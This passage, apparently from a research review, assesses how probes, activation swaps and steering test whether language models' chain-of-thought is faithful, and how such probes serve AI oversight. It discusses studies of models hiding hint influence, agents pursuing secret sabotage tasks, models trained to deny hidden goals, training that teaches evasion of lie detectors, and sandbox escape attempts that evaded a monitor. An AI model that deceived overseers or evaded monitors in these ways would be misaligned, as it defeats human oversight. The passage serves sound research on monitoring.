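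In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps depended strongly on neurons outside their usual range, and no swaps of whole activations did. The main exception was a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes looked suspicious after Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions. The low rates elsewhere suggest that the kinds of false success the test can detect are rare. But the test caught less than 3% of false successes that used unusual combinations, so these could be more common than the results indicate.

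These studies suggest several checks on a successful swap:

- **Swap the whole activation as well.** If only the chosen direction works, it may have opened a new route. However, the whole swap can also fail because two real effects cancel, as some of the features in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment did.
- **Use new questions.** A trained direction may work only for the examples it was trained on.
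- **Compare with controls.** Random directions, unrelated activations and arbitrary target words show how much the method can achieve without a real mechanism.
- **Look downstream.** Later neurons should behave as they do in ordinary runs that give the same answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise looks for a pattern in which swapping restores a behaviour, removal destroys it, and both effects hold on new examples. It also warns that swapping, like removal, may affect correlated properties together.

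### Moving reasoning into a direct answer

The same method can test what the activations in a chain of thought contain. Mehrafarin and Konstas, whose probes predict the results of such swaps, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each question twice, once with instructions to reason and once to give only the answer. They then replaced the answer-only run's activation at the end of the prompt with the activation from each reasoning token in turn, at the same layer. If the answer-only run then gave the correct answer, they labeled the swapped-in activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". On average over 25 tasks, 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

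The probes for this label also worked to some extent on other tasks. In each model, they beat chance on 587 of 600 pairs of different tasks, but the average AUROC was only about 0.7 within the same type of reasoning and lower between types. The signal shared across tasks may again partly reflect that the model is about to state an answer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction for each question from the average of its recovering activations minus half the average of its failed ones. They turned the direct run's activation to point that way, without changing its length:

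| Method | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, turned towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, turned towards the average failed activation | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, turned towards the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

The 85% and 86% can't be compared fairly with the chain of thought, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose which activations to include. They had many to choose from, since a chain averages about 200 tokens. On a yes-or-no question, activations that push the model towards "yes" regardless of the question would count as recovering the answer whenever "yes" was right. A direction built from them would then produce the right answer without containing a solution.

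The results for the task averages fit this explanation, since averaging over questions would cancel out the individual answers. A predictor that received only the direct prompt couldn't find useful directions either. But the directions seem to contain more than finished answers. On arithmetic problems, the altered model wrote out short calculations before answering, which suggests that some directions prompted it to work through the problem.

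In these experiments, the direct run acts as the decoder. A successful swap shows that the later layers can use the activation to produce the right answer in the direct run, but not that the original chain used it. Some of the activations that restored the right answer even came from chains that ended in a wrong one. The result also depends on which output is measured. Han and colleagues' swap changed which option the model named next but hardly affected its final answer. To test a faithfulness detector, researchers would need to check whether activations from a run that followed a hint make an unhinted run choose the hinted answer, not the correct one.

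### Do reasoned and direct answers use the same features?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied how reasoned and direct answers relate by removing features instead of swapping states. They recorded the activation at the answer position in a direct run and in a run with a chain of thought, and used one sparse autoencoder to break both activations into features. They then removed the features active in both runs from the direct run and measured how much the probability of its answer fell. They treat a large drop as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful.

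Across five models, removing the shared features reduced the probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect. Removing the shared features from the reasoned run had a similarly large effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Examples with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The effect also varied by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop in probability differed by up to 0.3 between adjacent layers.

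These are good reasons not to treat overlap as evidence of use. It is less clear that the drop measures faithfulness. Wang and colleagues tested only questions on which the direct and reasoned runs gave the same answer, so both activations came from a model about to write the same thing. They report checks that the shared features don't merely identify the answer. But if a model settled on an answer immediately and then wrote a justification, both runs could depend on the same features, and the unfaithful chain would get a high score. A chain that worked out something the direct run never computed might share fewer important features and get a low score, even if every step contributed to the answer.

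## Steering along the probe direction

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs:

h' = h + αw

Steering adds αw to the activation h, where w can be a probe's weights and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Unlike a swap, steering doesn't need a second run to supply the new value, and the researcher can make α as large as they like. If later layers respond to a weighted sum r·h, steering changes that sum by α(r·w), so a large enough α will change the behaviour unless r·w is zero.

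A steering effect shows that something downstream is sensitive to the direction, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour this way. Steering can cause a behaviour through a route the model doesn't usually use.

Two papers from 2026 describe steering models along directions that predict something about the models' reasoning. One concludes that its direction causally influences the answer, and the other that its signal has no causal role, but both conclusions are less secure than they sound.

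### Flipping an answer decoded before the reasoning

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on yes-or-no questions. They ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the activation at the colon, before the model had written anything.

Their probe direction was the average activation before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. They scored each new activation by how closely it aligned with this direction.

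| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is the sentence about sports plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 |

The last task was also the one where written reasoning helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. It makes sense that an answer the model still has to work out is harder to decode in advance.

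The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer by adding the probe direction at every token it wrote. This flipped the answer in over half of cases. That figure alone means little, because a strong push in any direction can ruin a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing between two options will change its answer about half of the time. The researchers therefore also steered along random directions of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's. The flip rate for random directions levelled off at around 50%, and the probe direction was more effective for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering flipped fewer answers than in the smaller ones.

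Cox and colleagues used very large pushes, with α from 2 to 20. Since w is the difference between the two averages, α = 1 is already enough to move an activation from the average "no" to the average "yes". At the higher strengths, many outputs contained no readable answer and were excluded from the flip rates.

The steered reasoning gives some idea of what the pushes did. A language model judged whether each text contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, it found the following:

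| Premises | Conclusion | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false | Follows | 47 |
| All true | Does not follow | 40 |
| At least one false | Does not follow | 108 |
| All true | Follows | 5 |

The last row probably consists of judge errors, since every answer in the sample was wrong. In the first group, the model invented support for the steered answer. Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered Qwen model equated it with whistleblowing and approved. In another case, a model changed "Mel finished above Ada" to "Ada finished above Mel". In the second group, a model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

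Cox and colleagues argue that a model needs working reasoning to choose a false premise that supports its answer, which is a fair point about the 47 cases. But more than half of the sample had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, and the share of such cases grew with steering strength. Damaged reasoning probably explains many of the flips, though it doesn't explain why the probe direction did better than random directions.

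#### Steering the answer itself

The experiment has a more serious flaw, which Cox and colleagues acknowledge. They steered every token after the prompt, including those where the model states its answer. The steering may therefore have changed the stated answer without affecting any earlier decision. The model that contradicted itself about limes behaved as we would expect in that case. The researchers randomised which option was A and which was B, which rules out a bias towards one letter as the cause of the flips, but the steering could still have biased the model towards whichever option means "yes".

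The invented premises appear before the answer, so steering must also have changed the reasoning in some cases. This doesn't show that the model had settled on an answer, because the direction might represent a general concept such as "implausible", which affects what the model writes and so leads it to a different answer. Cox and colleagues consider such a concept a more likely explanation than a feature that encodes "my answer is A".

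Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate the two routes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steers models towards emotions such as fear while they make risky choices, and one of its conditions steers only the thinking tokens. Another option is to steer tokens in the prompt. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* finds a direction for "this option is correct" at the end of each answer option, and reports that steering with it makes models invent reasoning for the chosen option.

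Cox and colleagues call the decoded answers "pre-committed", but another of their experiments suggests that this term is too strong. When they replaced a model's reasoning with three dots, the model usually kept its answer. But when they substituted reasoning edited to imply the opposite answer, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms, a task on which the probe predicted their normal answers almost perfectly. The models could therefore still revise answers that the probe could predict.

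#### Reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions on every task, including anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models mostly determine their answers while writing.

The steering method may also have been unsuitable for GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left this model out of their own steering experiments because they thought its design required a different technique.

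Two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had to decide whether to call a software tool. Before the models began reasoning, probes predicted the decision with AUROCs above 0.9. At the highest strengths, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed toward or away from a tool call. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

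So a null result on one reasoning model doesn't generalise to others. But Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered throughout the output, with pushes of 4 to 30 times the gap between the averages, so it is again unclear which route the effect took.

### An error signal that did not repair errors

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out problems. The model's own confidence ratings were much less informative, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones. After only the first step, a probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors but hide them.

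Part of the probe's signal may reflect problem difficulty. Among attempts at the same problem, the average error score was 0.28 for right attempts and 0.48 for wrong ones with the 3B model, and 0.45 and 0.50 with a 14B model. Some of the wrong answers may also not be reasoning errors. The probe did best on a 72B model, with an AUROC of 0.98, but that model solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model. A solution that reached the 512-token limit before giving an answer would presumably count as wrong, and the probe could easily detect from its last activation that it was unfinished.

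The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve accuracy in four ways:

| Method | Accuracy of the 3B model | Accuracy of the 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the activation along the probe direction | 53% → 47% to 56% | 60% → 60% to 64% |
| Choose the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12, instead of a random one | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Ask the model to revise its solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
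| Blend in activations from a correct attempt, half and half | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

They concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

Choosing between attempts and asking for revisions don't alter activations, so these methods can't show whether the model uses the signal. On about 90% of problems, at least one of the 12 attempts was right, but the probe was little or no better than chance at finding it, which counts against the "diagnostic" half of the conclusion. A better error signal would hardly have helped the revisions, because accuracy rose by just one percentage point even when the researchers asked for revisions only of solutions they knew to be wrong.

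Blending, which Yuan and colleagues consider the strongest causal test, changes the whole activation, and the half-and-half mixture made the output incoherent. Replacing the activation completely did less damage, leaving the 3B model with 35% accuracy. The mixture was probably worse because averaging activations from two different texts produces an off-distribution state. When the output is incoherent, we can't tell what the model would have done with a different error signal.

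The first method comes closest to a test of the probe's direction. With u as the probe's unit direction, the edit is

h' = h − α(h·u)u

Subtracting α times an activation's component along u multiplies that component by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 removes the component, and setting α = 2 reverses its sign. Suppose a positive component means "wrong" and a negative one means "right". With α = 2, an activation at +3 moves to −3, as intended, but an activation at −3 moves to +3, towards "wrong". Adding a constant amount would have moved both in the same direction.

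The same subtraction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% in the blending experiment, but Yuan and colleagues describe all their interventions as failures. They don't state how many problems they used, but all the 7B figures in that experiment are consistent with a set of 15. In that case, the model went from five correct answers to seven, which is far too small a change to show whether subtraction works.

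#### Using an error signal is different from repairing an error

A model might use an error signal to recheck a step, start again or express doubt. If so, subtracting the signal would make those responses rarer without correcting the error, and accuracy might fall. Yuan and colleagues looked for a rise in accuracy, so the lack of one is compatible with the model using the signal. To test for use, they would have needed to measure how often the model rechecked its work or lowered its stated confidence.

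Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models factual questions, allowed them to say "I don't know", and steered them towards "unknown". When a model's wrong answer had varied between attempts, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points. When the model had repeated the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even on questions the model had answered correctly in another attempt, so someone who measured only corrected answers would have missed the effect.

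Yuan and colleagues' results therefore support the narrower conclusion that the edits they tried did not reliably improve accuracy. Whether the models use the error signal is still unknown.

#### Detecting a wrong answer without finding the error

A signal that predicts a wrong answer may also contain too little information about the error to guide a repair. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong solutions by two Qwen3 reasoning models and had the models generate new continuations from many points in each. They distinguished three kinds of failure. In some solutions, the model almost never reached the right answer from any point. In others, it could do so until a particular step, but almost never afterwards. In the rest, it could still reach the right answer from the last point tested.

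A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier based on features of the text. For the larger model, the probe wrongly rated 81% of the solutions spoiled by a single step, and 47% of the recoverable ones, as more likely right than wrong. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, tended to give the spoiled solutions lower scores than the recoverable ones, the reverse of the first. "The model's error signal" may therefore depend partly on how researchers train the probe.

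Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the step where a solution went wrong. In ten runs on the smaller model, a probe trained for this never beat a rule that picked a late step using only the solution's length. The average of five such probes did beat the rule in one of two versions, so the activations may contain some information about the step. The labels were noisy because they came from only a few continuations at each point.

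If a direction mostly reflects that an answer will probably be wrong, there is little reason to expect that pushing the model's activations along it at every token will correct the faulty step. Yuan and colleagues' failure to improve accuracy is therefore less surprising, but it is no evidence about whether the model uses the signal for something else.

### Why a good probe can be a poor handle

Cox and colleagues steered along a difference between averages, while Yuan and colleagues steered along the weights of a trained classifier. These directions can be very different, because a classifier may give weight to a unit only to cancel noise, as in the earlier example of the two voxels.

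For example, two such units could be h1 = s + n and h2 = n, where the signal s is +1 or −1 and the noise n has a variance of 1. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s perfectly. If the network's output is h1 + h2 = s + 2n, the network uses the signal. Yet steering along the probe direction, (1, −1), doesn't change the output, because it raises h1 and lowers h2 by the same amount. Steering along the difference between the averages, (1, 0), does change it.

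Sadeghi and Becker studied this systematically, using a formula that moves gradually from one kind of direction to the other:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for noise, and a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ. In the two-unit example, w_λ points along (1 + λ, −1). Moving the activations a distance of 1 in this direction changes the output by 0 when λ is close to 0, by about 0.45 when λ is 1, and by nearly 1 when λ is very large.

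They compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, adjusting the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to Δμ than those that worked best for probing. They calculated these directions with a formula, so a trained probe may behave somewhat differently.

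Classifier weights are also less stable than the difference between averages. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each of their probes on five overlapping sets of questions. The two least similar versions of a probe's weights typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.99 for the difference between averages. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), probes for the values that a text emphasises were nearly perpendicular to the directions that could change that emphasis.

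The difference between averages isn't always a good steering direction. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, with questions such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A probe distinguished the two perfectly, but steering along the difference between the averages made the model invent answers more often. The researchers suggest that the difference reflected how the prompts were built. Directions based on the words that typically begin cautious answers or refusals worked better. In another test, on output formatting, a single direction both detected and controlled the format, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

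Many directions can decode the same property, and only some of them may affect behaviour. If steering along one direction has no effect, that is weak evidence about the others.

### Steering models to mention a hint

Steering might also make a model's reasoning more faithful, whether or not the model normally uses the probe direction. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) reports that steering made up to 46% of unfaithful chains of thought monitorable, with collateral effects below 5%.

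Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely this works. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with hints towards wrong answers. Their main direction was the average activation in reasoning that mentioned the hint minus the average in reasoning that didn't.

They measured the net change, the share of transcripts that started mentioning the hint minus the share that stopped. In one setting, 22% started and 16% stopped, for a net gain of six percentage points. Occhipinti and colleagues calculated their recovery rate only from initially unfaithful transcripts and reported losses separately, so the two studies' figures can't be compared directly.

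Steering worked reliably only on the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. With a hint from a Stanford professor, the net gain was 26 points on MMLU, 10 on a set of varied reasoning tasks and 6 on GPQA. Directions built from one type of hint or set of questions worked about as well on others, and so did directions built from template answers instead of the model's own. On GPQA, the size of the effect wasn't related to how well a probe could predict whether the model would mention the hint. But that comparison covered only four hints per model, with probe AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.70, so it could easily have missed a relationship.

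The improvement on MMLU looks impressive. Among answers that followed the hint, the share that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5%, and the model followed the hint about as often as before. But the published rates also make it possible to work out what happened when the model didn't follow the hint:

| Gemma-3 12B on MMLU | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option | 32% | 35% |
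| Mentioned the hint when it chose that option | 69% | 95% |
| Mentioned the hint when it chose another option (calculated) | about 59% | about 86% |

Mentions rose by about the same amount in both groups. Steering along the direction therefore seems to make the model talk about the hint more, whether or not the hint influenced its answer. This may still help an overseer, since it leaves fewer influences hidden. But a mention becomes less useful for telling which answers the hint changed.

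Steering had modest side effects. Accuracy fell by at most seven percentage points, and repetitive or incoherent reasoning became two to three points more common on average.

### Checks for a positive result

When steering changes behaviour, the first check is to compare the effect with those of many random directions of the same length. One is not enough, because a random direction can also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured rate of social events in a model's stories by seven to eight percentage points at the two highest steering strengths. It also helps to compare with a meaningful but unrelated direction, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did.

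Researchers should also report the size of the push relative to the differences that occur naturally. An effect that appears when the push is no larger than the gap between the two groups' averages is much better evidence about ordinary behaviour than one that appears only at ten times that gap.

Researchers should stop steering before the tokens they use to measure the result. They should also steer in both directions and predict the effect of each, since a general bias towards "yes" can look like control over a belief. For a hint detector, steering towards "influenced by the hint" should make the model choose whichever option the hint names, and steering away should restore the answer it gives without the hint.

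Even if all of this works, only removal or a swap can test whether the model relies on the information in its unsteered activations.

### Checks for a null result

If steering has no effect, researchers need evidence that the method could have worked before they conclude that the model doesn't use the property. Han and colleagues' steering experiment lacked that evidence. A better direction may also exist, so researchers should try the difference between average activations as well as the probe's weights, at several layers and strengths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is less reliable when the activation differences within pairs of training examples point in inconsistent directions. Researchers can check this consistency before they steer.

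Steering has to leave the output coherent, and the experiment has to measure something that would change if the model used the information. For an error signal, that could be how often the model rechecks its work. Steering at a single layer is not enough, because later layers may restore the original information from another copy, as they can after removal.

Finally, the sample has to be large enough to rule out an effect that would matter. If steering changes none of 15 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. With 300 answers and no changes, the upper limit is about 1%.

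## Choosing the evidence an oversight decision requires

An overseer may not need to remove, swap or steer activations, which takes a lot of work and often gives results that are hard to interpret. A probe might give good warnings of unfaithful reasoning even if the model never uses what the probe decodes, just as a smoke detector is useful although smoke doesn't cause fires.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan and colleagues (2026), takes a similar view of monitoring in general. It argues that monitorability matters for most practical purposes, and that proof that a model's reasoning is faithful is unnecessary. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of the model's actions, such as whether the model will cause harm. By that standard, a detector only has to predict those aspects.

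The opposing view is that a signal the model doesn't use can stop predicting the behaviour when conditions or training change. The probe might still score highly on the old test set while missing new cases. The size of this risk depends on why the signal predicts the behaviour.

### Three ways a signal can predict behaviour

Let S be the signal that a probe decodes and B the behaviour an overseer worries about, such as following a hint without disclosing it. There are three simple reasons why S might predict B:

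| Structure | Example | Changes that break the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| S drives B | S encodes "follow the hint", and later layers respond by choosing the hinted option | The model acquires a route to B that bypasses S, or later layers stop responding to S |
| A common cause, C, produces both | The model is unsure of its answer, which makes it follow hints and also produces S | Something other than C starts to cause B, C stops producing S, or C occurs without leading to B |
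| S follows from B | The model has already switched its answer, and later activations register the mismatch | The model stops registering the mismatch, or something harmless leaves the same trace |

In all three cases, the probe also fails if training moves S to a direction that the probe doesn't detect.

The common-cause structure supports the worry about unused signals, because training can change how well such a signal tracks the behavior. Suppose a model silently follows hints on the 20 questions out of 100 where it is unsure, and a probe for uncertainty flags all 20. Further training then makes the model more deferential, and it also silently follows hints on 20 questions where it is sure. The probe still detects uncertainty perfectly, but it now flags only 20 of the 40 questions where the model silently follows a hint.

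A signal that results from the behaviour appears whatever caused the behaviour. It can therefore be a more robust alarm than a signal that causes the behaviour, which misses cases where the behaviour arises another way. However, a signal that results from the behaviour arrives late, which is a problem for stopping an agent before it acts but not for reviewing a finished transcript.

If S causes B, a model that learns to keep S low when trained against the probe will also show less of B, unless it finds another way to produce B. In the other two structures, S can disappear while B continues. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with lie detectors can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. So a developer who uses a probe as a training signal, as *Drop the Act* does, has more reason to want causal evidence than one who only monitors the scores.

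Causal evidence helps an overseer predict which changes will break a probe, but it can't guarantee the prediction, because the mechanism can change along with the model's weights. If the overseer can collect labeled examples under the new conditions, testing the probe on them is more direct. Interventions are most useful when such examples are scarce, as with rare behaviour or situations that nobody can reproduce in a test.

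A signal can also drive behaviour but be mislabelled, as prompt length was in the toy network. If S encodes "this question is hard" and the model defers to hints on hard questions, an overseer who labels S "hint-following" will get a false alarm on every hard question without a hint.

### Prediction without the original computation

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much a monitor gains from the computation that produced the behaviour. They turned off written reasoning and gave four models questions with two possible answers, once with a hint and once without. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the model had answered. It had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

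One monitor received the activations from the original run. The others received activations from versions of that run in which the researchers had paraphrased the prompt, pasted the whole conversation into a single message, or added a system prompt (standing instructions to the model). Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run.

| Input to the monitor | AUROC across the four models |
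|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Conversation pasted into one message | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Paraphrased prompt | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| No activations, only the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities | 0.92 to 0.96 |

Across this task and a second one, in which a coding agent reviewed contributions that could contain planted instructions, the original run never beat the best alternative by more than 0.014. A monitor can therefore reach a high AUROC using activations that didn't produce the behaviour, so a high score is poor evidence that it has found the cause. These results don't rule out that the model used the decoded information in the original run, because processing nearly the same text may recreate that information.

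Access to the original run helped more in cases where rewording the prompt changed the label. In these cases, the AUROC of the log-probability gap fell by as much as 0.275. An overseer who wants to know whether a probe adds anything should therefore report its results on such cases separately. Oldfield and colleagues make no claim about why access to the original run helps.

### The best case for prediction alone

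Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They trained the probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, labeled by whether they contain a falsehood that the text reveals, such as the model misreporting the result of a tool call. They then tested the probes on sabotage by AI agents and on lies that the text doesn't reveal.

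For the sabotage tests, they gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second task that the user hadn't asked for. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers as the alarm. Steps from the start of the sabotage onwards counted as positives and earlier steps in the same runs as negatives, so a probe could not do well just by detecting that the agent had secret instructions.

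| Test | Results (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Sabotage in SHADE-Arena, 14 scenarios | 0.987 for the best probe, 0.977 for the best text monitor |
| Sabotage in BashArena, 628 tasks | 0.980 for the best probe, 0.976 for the best text monitor |
| False answers about Chinese politics, six models | At least 0.98 for every probe, except on the smallest model |
| False denials of a hidden goal, eight specially trained models | 0.63 to 0.997 for the main probe |

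The seemingly tiny gaps between probes and text monitors were much larger at a strict threshold. With 1% of harmless steps flagged, the best probe's catch rate for sabotage steps on Qwen3.5-397B was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the main text monitor's. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so the catch rates may be somewhat too high.

Across the nine models, every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. On most of the larger models, simple and complex probes scored within 0.05 of each other, but on Kimi K3 the linear probe reached 0.89 and the two probes that combined many tokens and layers reached 0.98.

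The text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning or system prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this comparison because they expect written reasoning to become less informative. The comparison doesn't show that probes beat a monitor that can read the reasoning.

#### A test with an answer key

One of their other tests resembles what a faithfulness detector would have to do. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten runs, then added a supposed answer key to the prompt. They kept only the answers that didn't mention the key, and asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. A "yes" counted as a lie if the key had changed the answer.

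They set each probe's threshold in advance so that it would flag 5% of honest transcripts like those in its training data. When they deleted the reasoning, their largest probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies in seven of the nine models and wrongly flagged at most 7% of honest answers. In the other two models, which were among the smallest, that probe and another complex one wrongly flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers.

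Leaving the reasoning in place raised the AUROC, but Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that the probes may have been detecting the hint in the text. The reasoning included the hint's name in 98% to 100% of the deceptive cases and in 60% to 74% of the honest ones. A detector that only checked for that name would therefore have an AUROC of roughly 0.62 to 0.70.

Deleting the reasoning may leave another shortcut. The honest and deceptive answers came from the same hinted prompts, so checking whether each answer matches the option named in the key would apparently separate most of them. As with Mirtaheri and Belkin's resistant cases, this check requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

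The hidden-goal test is harder to explain away. The researchers used models trained to pursue a goal, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular goal, but only one was telling the truth. Their transcripts had the same structure and contained no reasoning, so a reader couldn't have told from the text which model was lying, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The result doesn't show whether the models use the decoded signal, but a probe can serve as an alarm without that evidence.

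### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model produces 10,000 reasoning traces, of which 100 are unfaithful. A detector catches 90% of the unfaithful ones (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 5% of the faithful ones. It produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of traces that are unfaithful, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. The table compares this detector with one that has a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Those were about the median figures for Hollinsworth and colleagues' main probe on hidden goals.

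| | 90% recall, 5% false alarms | 40% recall, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 40 |
| False flags | 495 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 17% |
| Unfaithful traces missed | 10 | 60 |
| Share of unflagged traces that are unfaithful | 0.11% | 0.61% |

The first detector is very useful for human review, because reviewers check 585 traces instead of 10,000 and still see 90 of the 100 that matter.

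Blocking every flagged answer is harder to justify because it stops 5.5 faithful answers for each unfaithful one. It makes sense only if letting an unfaithful answer through does at least 5.5 times as much harm as blocking a faithful one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, with recall unchanged, for half of the flags to be right.

The second detector's flags are correct slightly more often, but a pass from it is much weaker evidence that a trace is faithful. The share of unfaithful traces is 1% overall and still 0.61% among those the second detector passes.

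An overseer needs to know the probe's recall at the threshold that will be used, because recall there can differ widely even when AUROC is nearly the same. On two of the models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was 0.90 and 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 2% it caught 17% of the lies in the first and 42% in the second.

### How laboratories use probes

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect attempted cyberattacks in user input, so these probes are not faithfulness detectors. They add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The best probes had error rates similar to those of a language-model classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

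The paper also describes a way to reduce the base-rate problem. The system passes requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and uses a language model to classify the rest. When it used the language model in 8% of cases, its error rate was lower than that of the probe or the language model alone, though the margin of error was wide.

One of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, lists large-scale activation monitoring. The monitoring covered transcripts from reinforcement learning, so it can reveal problems that arise during training as well as in use.

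Even so, developers more commonly have one AI system read another's actions and reasoning. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes this as typical practice in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and warns that several of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening. The technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

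*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), summarises the results. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about 6 minutes. In the weakest simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version without its safeguards.

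These trends make probes more attractive, but AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI's earlier *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which drew on 25 interviews with experts, similarly judged that the newer methods were not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also thinks interpretability methods don't yet match the monitoring of written reasoning, though they could one day match or exceed it. It therefore advises developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long problems.

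The results in *Telling FIBS* are a reason to expect more from probes, but they don't overturn this assessment. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false alarms are likely to be a problem in real use.

### Evidence for six decisions

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that a monitor can trigger either automated safeguards or human review, and that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. The evidence a probe needs depends on what happens when it fires and when it doesn't. In the table, "results" marks entries supported by experiments, and "judgement" marks entries based on argument.

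| Decision | Evidence needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
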